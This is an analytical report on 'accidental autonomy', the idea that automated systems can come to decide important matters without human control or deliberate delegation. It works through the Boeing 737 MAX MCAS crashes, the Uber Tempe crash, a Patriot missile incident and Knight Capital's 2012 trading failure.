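# Accidental autonomy: whether automated systems can escape human control without anyone deciding it

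## Automation, autonomy, control and failure

Accidental autonomy means that an automated system in effect decides something that matters, no human effectively controls the decision, and nobody chose this arrangement. A few safety engineers at or near the University of York used the phrase in 2019 and 2020, citing the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner as their example. The phrase is still rare, and no profession has agreed on this working definition.

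Accidental autonomy occurs when a machine makes a decision that no person controlled or meant to give it. Is this a special kind of risk, or an ordinary fault that engineers can find and fix in the usual way?

Different professions use several key words differently, including "decide". Here, a machine decides something when its output determines which of several things happens, such as whether the brakes come on or a loan application passes. This thin sense of the word doesn't require intention. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, a York thesis in philosophy, mostly avoids the word and writes of a system's "outputs" and "behaviour", partly to leave open whether machines have intentions at all. "Decision" is still a useful word, and it is used here only in the thin sense.

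### Automation and machine autonomy

Automation is an older and broader idea than autonomy. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, applies the word to any process or system that works without human intervention under specified conditions. Many simple devices qualify. Fire alarms and airbags have long acted without human control, according to bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a German research institute.

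It is harder to define what autonomy adds to automation, though most writers associate it with choice. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Any vacuum cleaner can vacuum, but the autonomous part of the robot replaces the owner's direction about when and where to do it. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, makes a similar distinction for cars. Cruise control holds the speed while the driver stays in charge, whereas an autonomous car can take decisions without the driver's input. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also emphasizes active decision making. It adds that classical automation works because engineers design the robot and its workspace together, while an autonomous robot has to cope with places that nobody arranged for it.

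In *The Safety of Autonomy*, the York safety engineers McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) build this second point into their definition. They start from the idea that an autonomous system can operate independently of human control. London's Docklands Light Railway meets that description, but it runs under a signalling system on tracks that barriers close off to people. Newer systems work in changing surroundings that they can only partly observe, towards goals that people can only partly specify. For example, a person driving from York to London decides the details along the way, and when a machine drives, it makes those decisions instead.

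The same engineers describe the machine's operation as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A barometer senses air pressure, and the system calculates an altitude from the reading, chooses an action and carries it out, which changes what it senses next. If the calculated altitude is wrong, the error can determine the outcome before the system does anything that looks like making a choice.

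Machine autonomy is a system's capacity to carry out a function without human intervention, whereas automation is what happens to an activity when machinery takes it over. Autonomy becomes interesting when the function includes a choice that a person would otherwise have made. There is no sharp line where it begins. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) does not draw one and instead treats autonomy as a sliding scale, with automatic devices at one end and full moral agents at the other. This makes accidental autonomy possible, at least in principle, because a system can move along the scale through a series of small changes without anyone deciding to make it autonomous.

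Accidental autonomy could be quite common under the looser definition adopted here, but it would be a very strange event under some official definitions. ISO/IEC reserve "autonomy" for a system that can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. The robot vacuum cleaner does not qualify, and presumably neither does a self-driving car that always goes where its passenger sends it. The standard even calls an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, an "automated entity". bidt notes that this definition of autonomy conflicts with several others, including one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which human operators or another system assign the goals.

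Taken literally, two definitions of autonomy make "accidental autonomy" close to a contradiction in terms, because both assume that people grant it. In explaining its definition of an AI system, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes autonomy as how far a system can learn or act without human involvement "following the delegation of autonomy and ...". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without user involvement, and treats it as a design decision separate from how capable the agent is.

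A definition can't settle whether accidental autonomy exists. It is clearer to use the term *delegated autonomy* for autonomy that an identifiable person or body chose to grant, and then ask whether there is any other kind.

Porter explains that when philosophers ascribe autonomy to people, they mean directing one's own life, which goes together with dignity, critical reflection and responsibility. A person who has this autonomy can deserve praise or blame. She calls it positive autonomy and says that today's machines have only negative autonomy, meaning that nobody is directing them at the time.

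In *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI, Wheeler similarly distinguishes a demanding sense of autonomy from a milder one. He bases the demanding sense on the philosopher Margaret Boden, who thought a machine was more autonomous the more its inner workings came from its own past experience, arose from within rather than from outside design, and could be examined and revised by the machine itself. Wheeler doubts that this is enough, because a fully autonomous agent would also have to form a plan for its life and adapt it in light of the evidence. In the milder sense, a system is autonomous if people cede a significant degree of control to it in its own domain, as they do with self-driving cars.

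Accidental autonomy concerns only the milder sense of autonomy. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. This offers little reassurance here, because a system with very little autonomy can still make one important decision.

### People in, on and off the loop

Porter distinguishes three ways a machine can be independent of people. It can work without their intervention, without their continuous oversight, or without explicit instruction, meaning that engineers did not write out the exact steps from input to output. A machine may be very independent in one way and much less so in another. For example, a car may do all of its own driving while people in a control room watch it constantly, and a program that does only one small part of a job may run unwatched.

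Engineers and lawyers usually describe the human role in terms of a loop, the machine's repeated cycle of sensing and acting. In Porter's usage, a person is *in the loop* when they intervene in the operation or stand by to intervene, *on the loop* when they monitor and oversee it, and *off the loop*, or out of it, when they do neither. One person can be both in and on the loop, and in practice should be, because nobody can intervene effectively without having paid attention.

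A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how poorly these words can describe what happens. Chesterman's account draws on press coverage and the investigators' preliminary report. An Uber test car was driving itself at about 40 miles per hour when Elaine Herzberg crossed the road in front of it, pushing a bicycle. The software classed her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed, but that function was off to reduce the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior". Uber had hired a safety driver to intervene in such cases. The system had no means of alerting the driver, and the police concluded that she had most likely been streaming a television show for the previous twenty minutes.

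The safety driver was supposed to be both in the loop and on the loop, but she was neither until it was too late. Chesterman explains the gap using the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation, which run from zero (the human does everything) to five (the human does nothing). At level two the car may steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level three the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. The Uber car was in theory a level two vehicle, but its driver behaved as though it were level three.

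This was mostly delegated autonomy rather than accidental autonomy. Uber chose to let the car drive and chose a person to back it up, but the backup didn't work. Still, presumably nobody at the company decided that the car should drive that street with no supervision at all, and a proponent of the concept could call that part accidental.

The inattention was unsurprising. Porter observes that continuous oversight is physically and psychologically taxing, that overseers tend to overestimate a system's accuracy, and that with some learned systems even a conscientious overseer sees only part of what is going on. "In the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's role, which may or may not give them any control. Researchers have tried to define what would count as control in a separate literature on "meaningful human control".

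### Faults, errors and failures

The rival answer to the opening question was "a fault like any other", and engineers define faults fairly exactly. People often use fault, error and failure more or less interchangeably, but Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, arrange them in a chain. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's total state, including its stored information and physical condition, that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause, or supposed cause, of the error.

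Suppose the specification for a heating controller in a block of flats requires the boiler to run whenever the outdoor temperature is below 5°C. A programming mistake makes the program drop minus signs. This mistake is the fault, and it lies dormant all summer. One winter night the outdoor sensor reads −8, and the program stores 8. The wrong number in memory is the error. If a new, correct reading overwrites it before the program next checks whether to run the boiler, the error has no effect. Otherwise the boiler stays off and the flats go cold, which is the failure. This is an ordinary software failure, in which software departs from its specification.

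Now suppose that the programmer made no mistake, and that the specification instead requires the boiler to stay off whenever the sensor in the entrance hall reads 19°C or more. The hall faces south and warms up on a bright January day, so the boiler stays off. On the north side of the building, an elderly tenant's bedroom falls to 9°C, and she becomes dangerously ill. The program has followed its specification exactly, so it would pass any test against that specification.

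Avižienis and colleagues judge correct service by what the system is for, which the written specification only attempts to describe. Service that complies with the specification still counts as a failure if it is unacceptable to the people who depend on it, so this case doesn't need a new term. The cause is a *specification fault*, in this case the unwarranted assumption that a warm hall means warm bedrooms. Avižienis and colleagues concede that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

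Engineers already have a term for the cold bedroom case, but it also looks a little like accidental autonomy, a competing description. The controller in effect determined how cold the tenant's room would get, she could not overrule it, and nobody had decided to leave that to a controller.

Engineers usually count both mistakes and bad decisions as accidental if nobody meant harm, although Avižienis and colleagues put incompetence in a separate class. In "accidental autonomy", the word means more narrowly that nobody decided the machine should make a particular decision, even though every step that led to it may have been deliberate.

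### Opacity

People often lose control of a system because they can't see how it works. A system is opaque when the people concerned can't know how or why it produces its outputs. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity.

One source of opacity is secrecy. The maker of the heating controller may treat its switching rule as a trade secret, so the landlord never learns about the hall sensor. Another is lack of expertise, as when the caretaker has the program but can't read code. The third is machine learning itself and the scale at which such systems operate. When engineers write explicit rules, as Porter explains, the input and the starting state determine the output, and they can prove that the program meets a well-defined specification. When they train a system on data, it learns how to reach the desired result without anyone writing down the steps,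 so even its developers can't always predict what it will do.

Disclosure deals with secrecy, and an expert or a decent manual deals with the caretaker's problem. But a learned model may stay opaque even after its makers have published everything and experts have read it.

Opacity may help to explain why nobody noticed that a decision had moved to a machine, but it is neither necessary for accidental autonomy nor proof of it. Hardly anyone knows why a spam filter caught a particular message, yet the filter's autonomy was delegated, because the company that runs the mail service installed it to sort the mail. The program that left the bedroom cold could be ten lines long and pinned to the boiler-room wall, and its autonomy would still be accidental.

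### Four tests of a risk concept

Avižienis and colleagues complained in 2004 of the "unnecessarily confusing introduction of purportedly “new” concepts" for threats that engineers already knew. That is a fair warning to anyone using a new phrase such as "accidental autonomy". The four tests below are for judging whether the phrase is worth keeping. They were devised for this report and come from no standard, so someone using different tests might reach a different verdict.

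The concept of accidental autonomy is useful only if it distinguishes the cases it covers from those it doesn't. An airbag clearly falls outside it, because its makers meant it to fire without human approval. The heating controller is harder to classify, because the landlord gave it the job of switching the boiler on and off, but nobody gave it the job of deciding whether a tenant should sleep at 9°C. If every unforeseen effect of a machine counts as a "decision" that nobody delegated, then nearly every accident involving a machine qualifies, and the concept is too broad to be useful. Its defenders need a principled way to say which description of the decision is right.

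The concept of accidental autonomy must also add something to existing categories. "Specification fault" already covers the cold bedroom. To be useful, the concept would have to identify cases that the older vocabulary misses, or show that cases engineers now classify separately have something important in common.

A useful concept would also help explain and predict accidents, because anyone can label one afterwards. For instance, an engineer could use it to judge which of two systems, equally reliable on paper, is more likely to end up with a decision that nobody controls.

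The last and perhaps hardest of the four tests is whether accidental autonomy needs a remedy of its own, as it should if it is a further kind of problem. Correcting a line of code fixes the dropped minus sign, and rewriting the specification to put sensors in the bedrooms fixes the hall sensor problem. One candidate for a separate remedy is the extra safety analysis that McDermid and colleagues propose for autonomous systems, which begins with engineers defining the system's autonomous capabilities. Engineers are unlikely to begin that analysis for something they regard as a boiler switch. The term "accidental autonomy" would be useful if calling the switch autonomous led them to do the analysis and they found the cold bedroom before the tenant fell ill, but not if they would have rewritten the same line of the specification anyway.

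## Where the term comes from and the Boeing 737 MAX

The phrase "accidental autonomy" comes from two short pieces about the same software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down by adjusting the tail. On two flights, a bad sensor reading led MCAS to do this repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

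### McDermid's blog post

The earlier piece is *Accidental autonomy*, a University of York blog post of 8 November 2019 by John McDermid, who directed the university's Assuring Autonomy International Programme. McDermid accepts that Boeing may never have thought of MCAS as an autonomous system, but argues that it was autonomous in effect because it "took decisions about stall without involving the pilots". (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.) He adds that at the time of the Lion Air crash, the pilots didn't even know that MCAS existed.

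The phrase appears only in the title, and McDermid doesn't define it. But his argument implies that a system is autonomous if it acts without the people who are supposed to be in charge, whatever its makers call it.

Most of the post is about what follows from describing MCAS this way. The central technical problem becomes *handover*, when a person has to take control back from a machine. McDermid argues that pilots need knowledge and time to do this. Their knowledge comes partly from training and partly from understanding the aircraft. The design has to give them enough time to assess the situation and the information to work out a response. He suggests that engineers could use both requirements to guide a design and then to check it.

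He applies the ethical principle that "ought implies can": if pilots ought to override MCAS when it goes wrong, its designers must make sure they can. He also questions how far the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had relied on Boeing to certify its own aircraft.

McDermid thought it was too early for ethical judgements because the accident reports were not yet final. But Indonesia's investigators had published their final report two weeks earlier, on 25 October, and the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) covered it the same day. Only the Ethiopian report was unfinished, and it took another three years.

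### Faulkner and Nicholson's causes

In *The Emergence of Accidental Autonomy* (2020), Faulkner and Nicholson were more interested in how such a system comes about. They presented the paper on 11 February 2020 at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, a meeting of safety engineers in York. According to their later blog post, *Chronic unease* (University of York, 2020), Alastair Faulkner was an engineer at the company Abbeymeade, and Mark Nicholson was a senior lecturer at York in McDermid's programme.

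The paper's abstract comes close to defining accidental autonomy when it describes it as "systems without human oversight that implement safety-related functionality or services". An airbag also fits that description, so the word "accidental" must exclude it, presumably by referring to the system's history. The abstract briefly lists several causes but doesn't match any of them to a particular feature of the 737 MAX, so the examples given here are interpretations.

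Faulkner and Nicholson write that accidental autonomy emerges "when differences in models compete over resources and control". A model here is probably a picture of the aircraft and its situation, either in a pilot's mind or built into software by a programmer. On a 737 MAX with a bad sensor, the pilots faced a climbing aircraft and confusing instruments, while MCAS was responding to a reading that the nose was dangerously high. Both were moving the same part of the tail. Faulkner and Nicholson mention failure at the interface between human and machine as one form of this competition. The idea resembles the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents, in which controllers act on mistaken models.

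Faulkner and Nicholson use their own term, "additionality", for how the danger builds up. Technology changes in small steps, and pressure to cut costs encourages engineers to build on what they already have. Together these steps affect safety, even though each one matters little. They call additionality a "system safety property", which suggests that engineers can find it only by looking at the whole system. A reviewer who examines each change separately may have good reason to approve every one.

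Reuse makes this worse, because a reused part keeps the compromises made for its earlier use. Relying on one sensor may be acceptable when a false reading only sets off an unnecessary warning, but not when the same reading also moves the tail. *Chronic unease* notes that data "has a habit of being consumed by systems it was not produced for", sometimes without the designer's knowledge. The abstract extends the point to processes. A company that reuses its old way of approving designs may also reuse assumptions that no longer hold.

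The people who approve a system are supposed to catch this. But Faulkner and Nicholson point out that when a system has many reused parts, its approval depends on how well the assessor knows those parts in their new setting. An assessor who knows a component well from its previous use could easily miss what it does in the new system.

*Data, Data Everywhere* (Faulkner, 2020), published that same month in a safety engineers' newsletter, describes a hypothetical case that would be difficult for an assessor. A safety analysis calls for two independent channels, built in different ways. At the last minute, someone proposes to put all of the system's behaviour in a database running on ordinary hardware, and claims that hardware failures would not affect safety. The standards contain a lot of guidance on hardware and software but very little on data, which now determines the system's safety-related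 behaviour. Faulkner concludes that, until the profession agrees on how to handle such systems, acceptance will depend heavily on who the assessor is. He is writing about data rather than autonomy, but this is one way an important function could end up where nobody is checking for it.

The remaining causes in the abstract involve people overestimating their understanding. Engineers may assume that a design, or their description of where it will operate, is complete. Faulkner and Nicholson also blame "the allure of fast software development", presumably because changing a program is much quicker than changing an airframe.

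Searches of the web, preprint servers and the news found no third publication that uses the phrase, although the computer scientist Martyn Thomas has written about a related idea, "accidental systems". The two known uses are not very independent. They came out three months apart, from overlapping circles at one university, and rely on the same example, so the details of that example are unusually important.

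### How MCAS worked

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an airliner's tail. Tilting it makes the aircraft's nose tend to rise or fall. Pilots call this adjustment *trim*, and on the 737 they normally make it with an electric switch on the control column. They can also pull or push the column itself, which moves a separate surface behind the stabiliser. The further the trim is from where it should be, the harder they have to pull.

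MCAS was a program that trimmed the nose down by itself. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS was meant to improve how the aircraft handled in manual flight with the flaps up and at a high angle of attack. Flaps are the panels that pilots extend from the wing for take-off and landing, and the angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose rise too easily at high angles. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that Boeing added MCAS to satisfy the certification rules.

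The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor gave a wrong reading, MCAS could not detect the error. Indonesian investigators told the families of the Lion Air victims that the system relied too heavily on a single sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Boeing also made MCAS much stronger during development. The original design could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where a given stabiliser movement has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

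KNKT found that neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS. Boeing nevertheless assumed that pilots would immediately recognise a malfunction and override it, and that this would "not require exceptional piloting skill or strength", in the words of the Indonesian report, as reproduced on *Lion Air Flight 610*, a website about the crash. In September 2020 the US House of Representatives' transport committee reported that federal guidance allowed pilots four seconds to respond to such a fault, but that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

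This history fits Faulkner and Nicholson's idea of additionality quite well. Relying on a single sensor is easier to defend if the software can barely move the tail, and leaving the software out of the manual is easier to defend if any pilot can correct it within four seconds. Both choices look much worse with a stronger MCAS and slower pilots. Still, people made each of these choices, and some of them knew about several of the choices at once. Whether anyone chose the combination is a separate question from who was responsible for the crashes.

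### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on the aircraft, which had been showing faults in its speed and altitude displays for several days. KNKT found that the replacement read 21 degrees wrong. The engineer didn't have the recommended test equipment and used an alternative method that the manual allowed, but did not record the results, and no one noticed the error.

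On the next flight, to Jakarta, the left *stick shaker*, which rattles the control column to warn of an approaching stall, ran the whole way. MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the crew turned off the electric trim with a pair of cut-out switches. They landed safely and reported some of the faults, but didn't mention the stick shaker or their use of the switches.

A different crew took off from Jakarta at 6:20 the next morning. The left stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway. The captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes, and within two minutes the first officer told air traffic control that they had a "flight control problem".

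About two minutes after take-off, the flaps retracted fully and automatic trim pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. MCAS worked only with the flaps up, so extending them kept it from acting for nearly three minutes, though gentler automatic trimming continued. The flaps were then retracted again, with no discussion on the cockpit voice recording, and MCAS started as soon as they were up. The crew had no way of knowing that moving the flaps had switched MCAS off and then on again.

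KNKT's timeline shows 21 MCAS activations over the next five minutes or so, each lasting between one and seven seconds. The crew, usually the captain, countered every one by trimming the nose back up. MCAS usually began again about five seconds after they released the trim switch. Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which he couldn't find at first, and the controller kept giving the crew new headings. Neither pilot identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser, the fault the cut-out switches were there to deal with.

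At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The timeline records no explanation of what he had been doing with the trim switch. The first officer also trimmed up, but mostly for only a second or two at a time, which was not enough to counteract MCAS. In less than a minute the trim fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, and the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to the controller, replied that it was OK. The recording ended at 6:31:54.

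KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. It also found that the many alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the distraction of talking to air traffic control made the aircraft harder to control. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, said in the Los Angeles Times that the report confirmed Boeing's failure to ensure a safe design and the FAA's inadequate oversight.

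Much of this supports McDermid. The pilots lacked the knowledge he thought a handover required, and they had to look for it in a checklist for the wrong problem while MCAS interrupted them about every fifteen seconds. There was also a handover between the two pilots, which he didn't discuss, and neither of them knew what was being handed over.

The previous day's crew had the same faulty sensor and knew no more about MCAS, but they stopped it. A crew could therefore control the system without knowing what it was, but this control was very unreliable because it depended on recognising a familiar fault from unfamiliar symptoms. Under the working definition, accidental autonomy requires that no human *effectively* controls the decision, and the two flights suggest that effective control is a matter of degree.

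### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Pilots had heard of MCAS by the time of the Ethiopian crash. Aviation Week reports that Boeing and the FAA decided in the weeks after the Lion Air crash that airlines needed information about it. Regulators in many countries, including Ethiopia, ordered airlines to pass Boeing's instructions on to their pilots but did not require formal training.

Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) published its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* on 23 December 2022. On this flight too, the left stick shaker came on immediately after take-off. EAIB found that the aircraft pitched down four times without the pilots commanding it, and that they did not recover from the last. The flight lasted six minutes.

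According to Ethiopia's preliminary report of April 2019, the pilots used the cut-out switches, as Boeing had recommended, after MCAS had pushed the nose down. With the electric trim off, they could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, and the first officer reported that this wasn't working. At high speed, air pressure on the tail can make the wheel very hard to turn. The crew then appear to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

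EAIB's final report on Ethiopian 302 led to an unusual public argument between investigators. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the report's probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS", which resulted from a false angle-of-attack reading. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* notes that EAIB named no cause other than the activation of MCAS.

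EAIB left out the comments that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had sent on a draft, and the NTSB (2022) published them itself on 27 December. A week later the French investigation bureau, BEA, issued its own statement, *Safety investigation into the accident to the Boeing 737 registered ET-AVJ* (2023). Both agencies questioned EAIB's findings and suggested changes, according to Key.Aero's *Ethiopian 737 MAX crash report criticised US and French investigators*.

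The NTSB and EAIB agreed that false sensor values caused MCAS to pitch the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the ground. One disagreement was about why the sensor failed. According to the state news agency, ENA (2022), the Ethiopian transport minister said that it had failed immediately after take-off and that nothing had been wrong before then. The NTSB believed that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and complained that EAIB had ignored its evidence. The cause of the failure matters a good deal to Boeing and the airline, but much less to the question of autonomy, because MCAS would have behaved the same way whatever had broken the sensor.

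They also disagreed about what the pilots had known. The head of the Ethiopian investigation blamed Boeing for not disclosing problems with MCAS "early and attentively", according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022). The NTSB called the EAIB's finding about missing documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash.

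The most important disagreement for accidental autonomy was about whether the pilots could have saved the aircraft. In comments quoted by Aviation Week, the NTSB said that "appropriate crew management of the event", following the procedures of the time, would have allowed them to recover. If so, the pilots had a means of control and used it badly; otherwise their control was only nominal, because they had the formal power to stop MCAS but not the time, knowledge or means to use it.

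The NTSB's claim shows at most that a crew who did everything correctly would have survived, which doesn't quite settle this. McDermid's "ought implies can" requires more, because a designer has to plan for ordinary pilots, who in this case had written instructions, no formal training and six minutes in a cockpit with the stick shaker running. EAIB's report doesn't settle it either, if it attributes the crash to MCAS alone and pays little attention to what the crew did. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports that Guzzetti, who had also worked as an NTSB investigator, said he had no doubt that MCAS "played a major role". One can agree with him and still think better crew management would have saved the flight.

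The Ethiopian crash is a weaker example of accidental autonomy than the Lion Air crash. By March 2019, Boeing and the regulators knew what MCAS could do on a false reading. They decided that the aircraft could keep flying, with pilots who had read the instructions as the safeguard. That was a bad decision, but it makes it hard to claim that nobody had chosen the arrangement. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide only after the second crash, and it stayed grounded for 20 months.

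### A bad specification or an unrecognised decision-maker

Engineers can describe both crashes without using the word "autonomy" or treating MCAS as a decision-maker. A sensor supplied a false angle, and the software stored it and moved the tail as its requirements specified. As far as anyone has shown, no coding mistake in MCAS contributed to either crash. The requirements were at fault because they allowed a single sensor to trigger the system and allowed the system to restart each time a pilot corrected it. This is what Avižienis and colleagues call a specification fault, like that of the boiler controller that relies on a sensor in a sunny hall.

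The other reading is that Boeing had put a second controller in the cockpit without recognising it as one. Curran, Kennings and Shin (2023), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, describe the aircraft in much this way, though they don't use McDermid's phrase. They treat the 737 MAX as a semi-autonomous system, in which a human operator and an autonomous controller can give conflicting commands and something has to determine which prevails. A designer can favour either by default, but in their view both defaults can be catastrophic, because a sensor can mislead the software and people make mistakes. Their analysis supports the claim that MCAS was a controller in its own right, but it doesn't show that nobody at Boeing had realised this.

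If MCAS did decide something, it decided how far to tilt the stabiliser, and whether to tilt it again after a pilot had tilted it back. Calling these "decisions about stall" is too loose, because Boeing added MCAS to improve handling, and the system's only information about a stall was a number from one sensor. Boeing clearly meant MCAS to tilt the stabiliser, so that much was delegated autonomy. It is far less clear that anyone at Boeing meant it to override a captain 21 times in about five minutes. Those repeated overrides are probably the best candidate in this case for a decision that nobody gave to the machine.

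Even so, MCAS is a slightly awkward example of autonomy, including by the standard that McDermid and colleagues set in 2024. It sensed very little of its surroundings, but its goal was clear and it followed a short, fixed rule.

The two readings rest on the same facts and differ mainly in what they would have led an engineer to check before the first crash. An engineer who compared the program with its requirements would have passed it, while one who asked who controls the tail when the pilot and the software disagree would have had to find out how often MCAS could restart, what the pilots knew about it and how many seconds they had. A careful engineer could have asked all of this without calling MCAS autonomous, so defenders of the term need to show that using it would have made engineers more likely to ask.

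## The case that accidental autonomy is a distinct risk

McDermid, Faulkner and Nicholson describe what accidental autonomy looks like and how it might come about, but none of them argues at any length that it is a separate kind of risk. One could argue this from the three conditions in the working definition: a system in effect decides something that matters, no human effectively controls the decision, and nobody chose to give it to the machine. The argument would be that all three can hold in a system that works exactly as specified, so engineers who look only for faults will miss the problem.

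### The three conditions

A system meets the first condition if its output determines something important. A spelling checker that underlines a word doesn't qualify, but many devices do, so this condition isn't very selective.

The second condition needs an account of effective control. In the defence think tank report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) divides control into the ability to predict what a system will do where it is being used, including when it will fail, and the ability to correct it when it doesn't do what its operators intended. Either ability can partly make up for the lack of the other. A driving instructor can use a second brake pedal when a learner does something unpredictable, and someone who posts a letter knows where it will go even though they can't call it back. The Lion Air pilots could not predict what MCAS would do, and unless they recognised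 the fault, they could correct it only for a few seconds at a time.

The third condition separates accidental autonomy from delegated autonomy. Without it, the concept would include airbags, fuses and emergency lift brakes, which act before anyone could stop them but do so by design. Scharre's account doesn't help with this distinction, because he treats autonomy as something people delegate.

The word "accidental" is slightly misleading here. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes two ways a state can escalate a conflict without meaning to. In accidental escalation, the state never intended the act itself, which might result from a malfunction. In inadvertent escalation, the state acts deliberately but doesn't know that it is crossing an adversary's red line. Accidental autonomy is closer to inadvertent escalation. Boeing's engineers meant to strengthen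 MCAS, but they may not have realised how much control this took from the pilots.

It is also hard to say what nobody chose when autonomy is accidental. One test is to imagine asking the people responsible, the day before the accident, whether the machine makes this kind of decision without a person being able to overrule it. The autonomy was delegated if they would have said yes, however badly it turned out, and accidental if they would have said no and been wrong.

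An airbag's maker would say yes, but someone at Boeing, asked whether MCAS could keep moving the tail against a captain who kept moving it back, might well have said that the pilot could always overrule it, since Boeing assumed pilots would quickly override a malfunction. That is a guess, and the test will often depend on guesses unless someone wrote down what people believed at the time.

### Why fixing faults would not be enough

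Whether anyone granted a decision to a machine is a separate question from whether the machine met its written specification. If the two are independent, all four combinations of answers should be possible.

| | The system met its specification | The system departed from its specification |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone granted the decision** | An airbag fires in a crash | A boiler program drops minus signs; Knight Capital's trading software keeps buying and selling after it has filled its orders |
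| **Nobody granted the decision** | MCAS repeatedly overrides a captain; a boiler controller leaves a tenant's bedroom at 9°C | A Patriot missile battery fires at a missile that doesn't exist |

Scharre describes the Patriot case, which comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After a US Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft in March, the army kept its Patriots on standby so that they couldn't fire automatically. On 2 April another battery reported an incoming ballistic missile. The report was false, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but either didn't know or had forgotten that it was in automatic mode and would fire once ready. The battery fired a missile that hit a US Navy jet and killed the pilot.

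The false missile report was a malfunction. The decision to fire was a separate problem, because the operator had handed it to the machine without meaning to. (Somebody had presumably put the battery in automatic mode, so one could argue about which row it belongs in.)

Fixing a fault moves a case from the right-hand column to the left. If engineers eliminated the Patriot's false reports, the next operator to bring it to "ready" in automatic mode could still mistakenly give it the decision to fire. To move a case from the bottom row to the top, someone has to either decide openly that the machine should have the decision or take it away from the machine. Debugging does neither, and MCAS had no known bug to fix.

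This argument depends on "specification" meaning the written specification. By the broader standard of Avižienis and colleagues, MCAS and the cold bedroom belong in the right-hand column, and the bottom-left cell contains only systems that haven't yet done any harm. The table also shows only that accidental autonomy can remain after faults are removed, not that it often does.

### Small changes and Knight Capital

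Accidental autonomy can arise in at least four ways. One is the build-up of small changes, which Faulkner and Nicholson call additionality. The collapse of Knight Capital's trading on 1 August 2012 is an unusually well-documented example of such a build-up, although it is doubtful that the result was accidental autonomy.

Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The facts here come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

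Knight's order router, SMARS, took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending small orders once the original was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the original was filled.

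In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg, old code that Knight intended to delete. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When trading began, the setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

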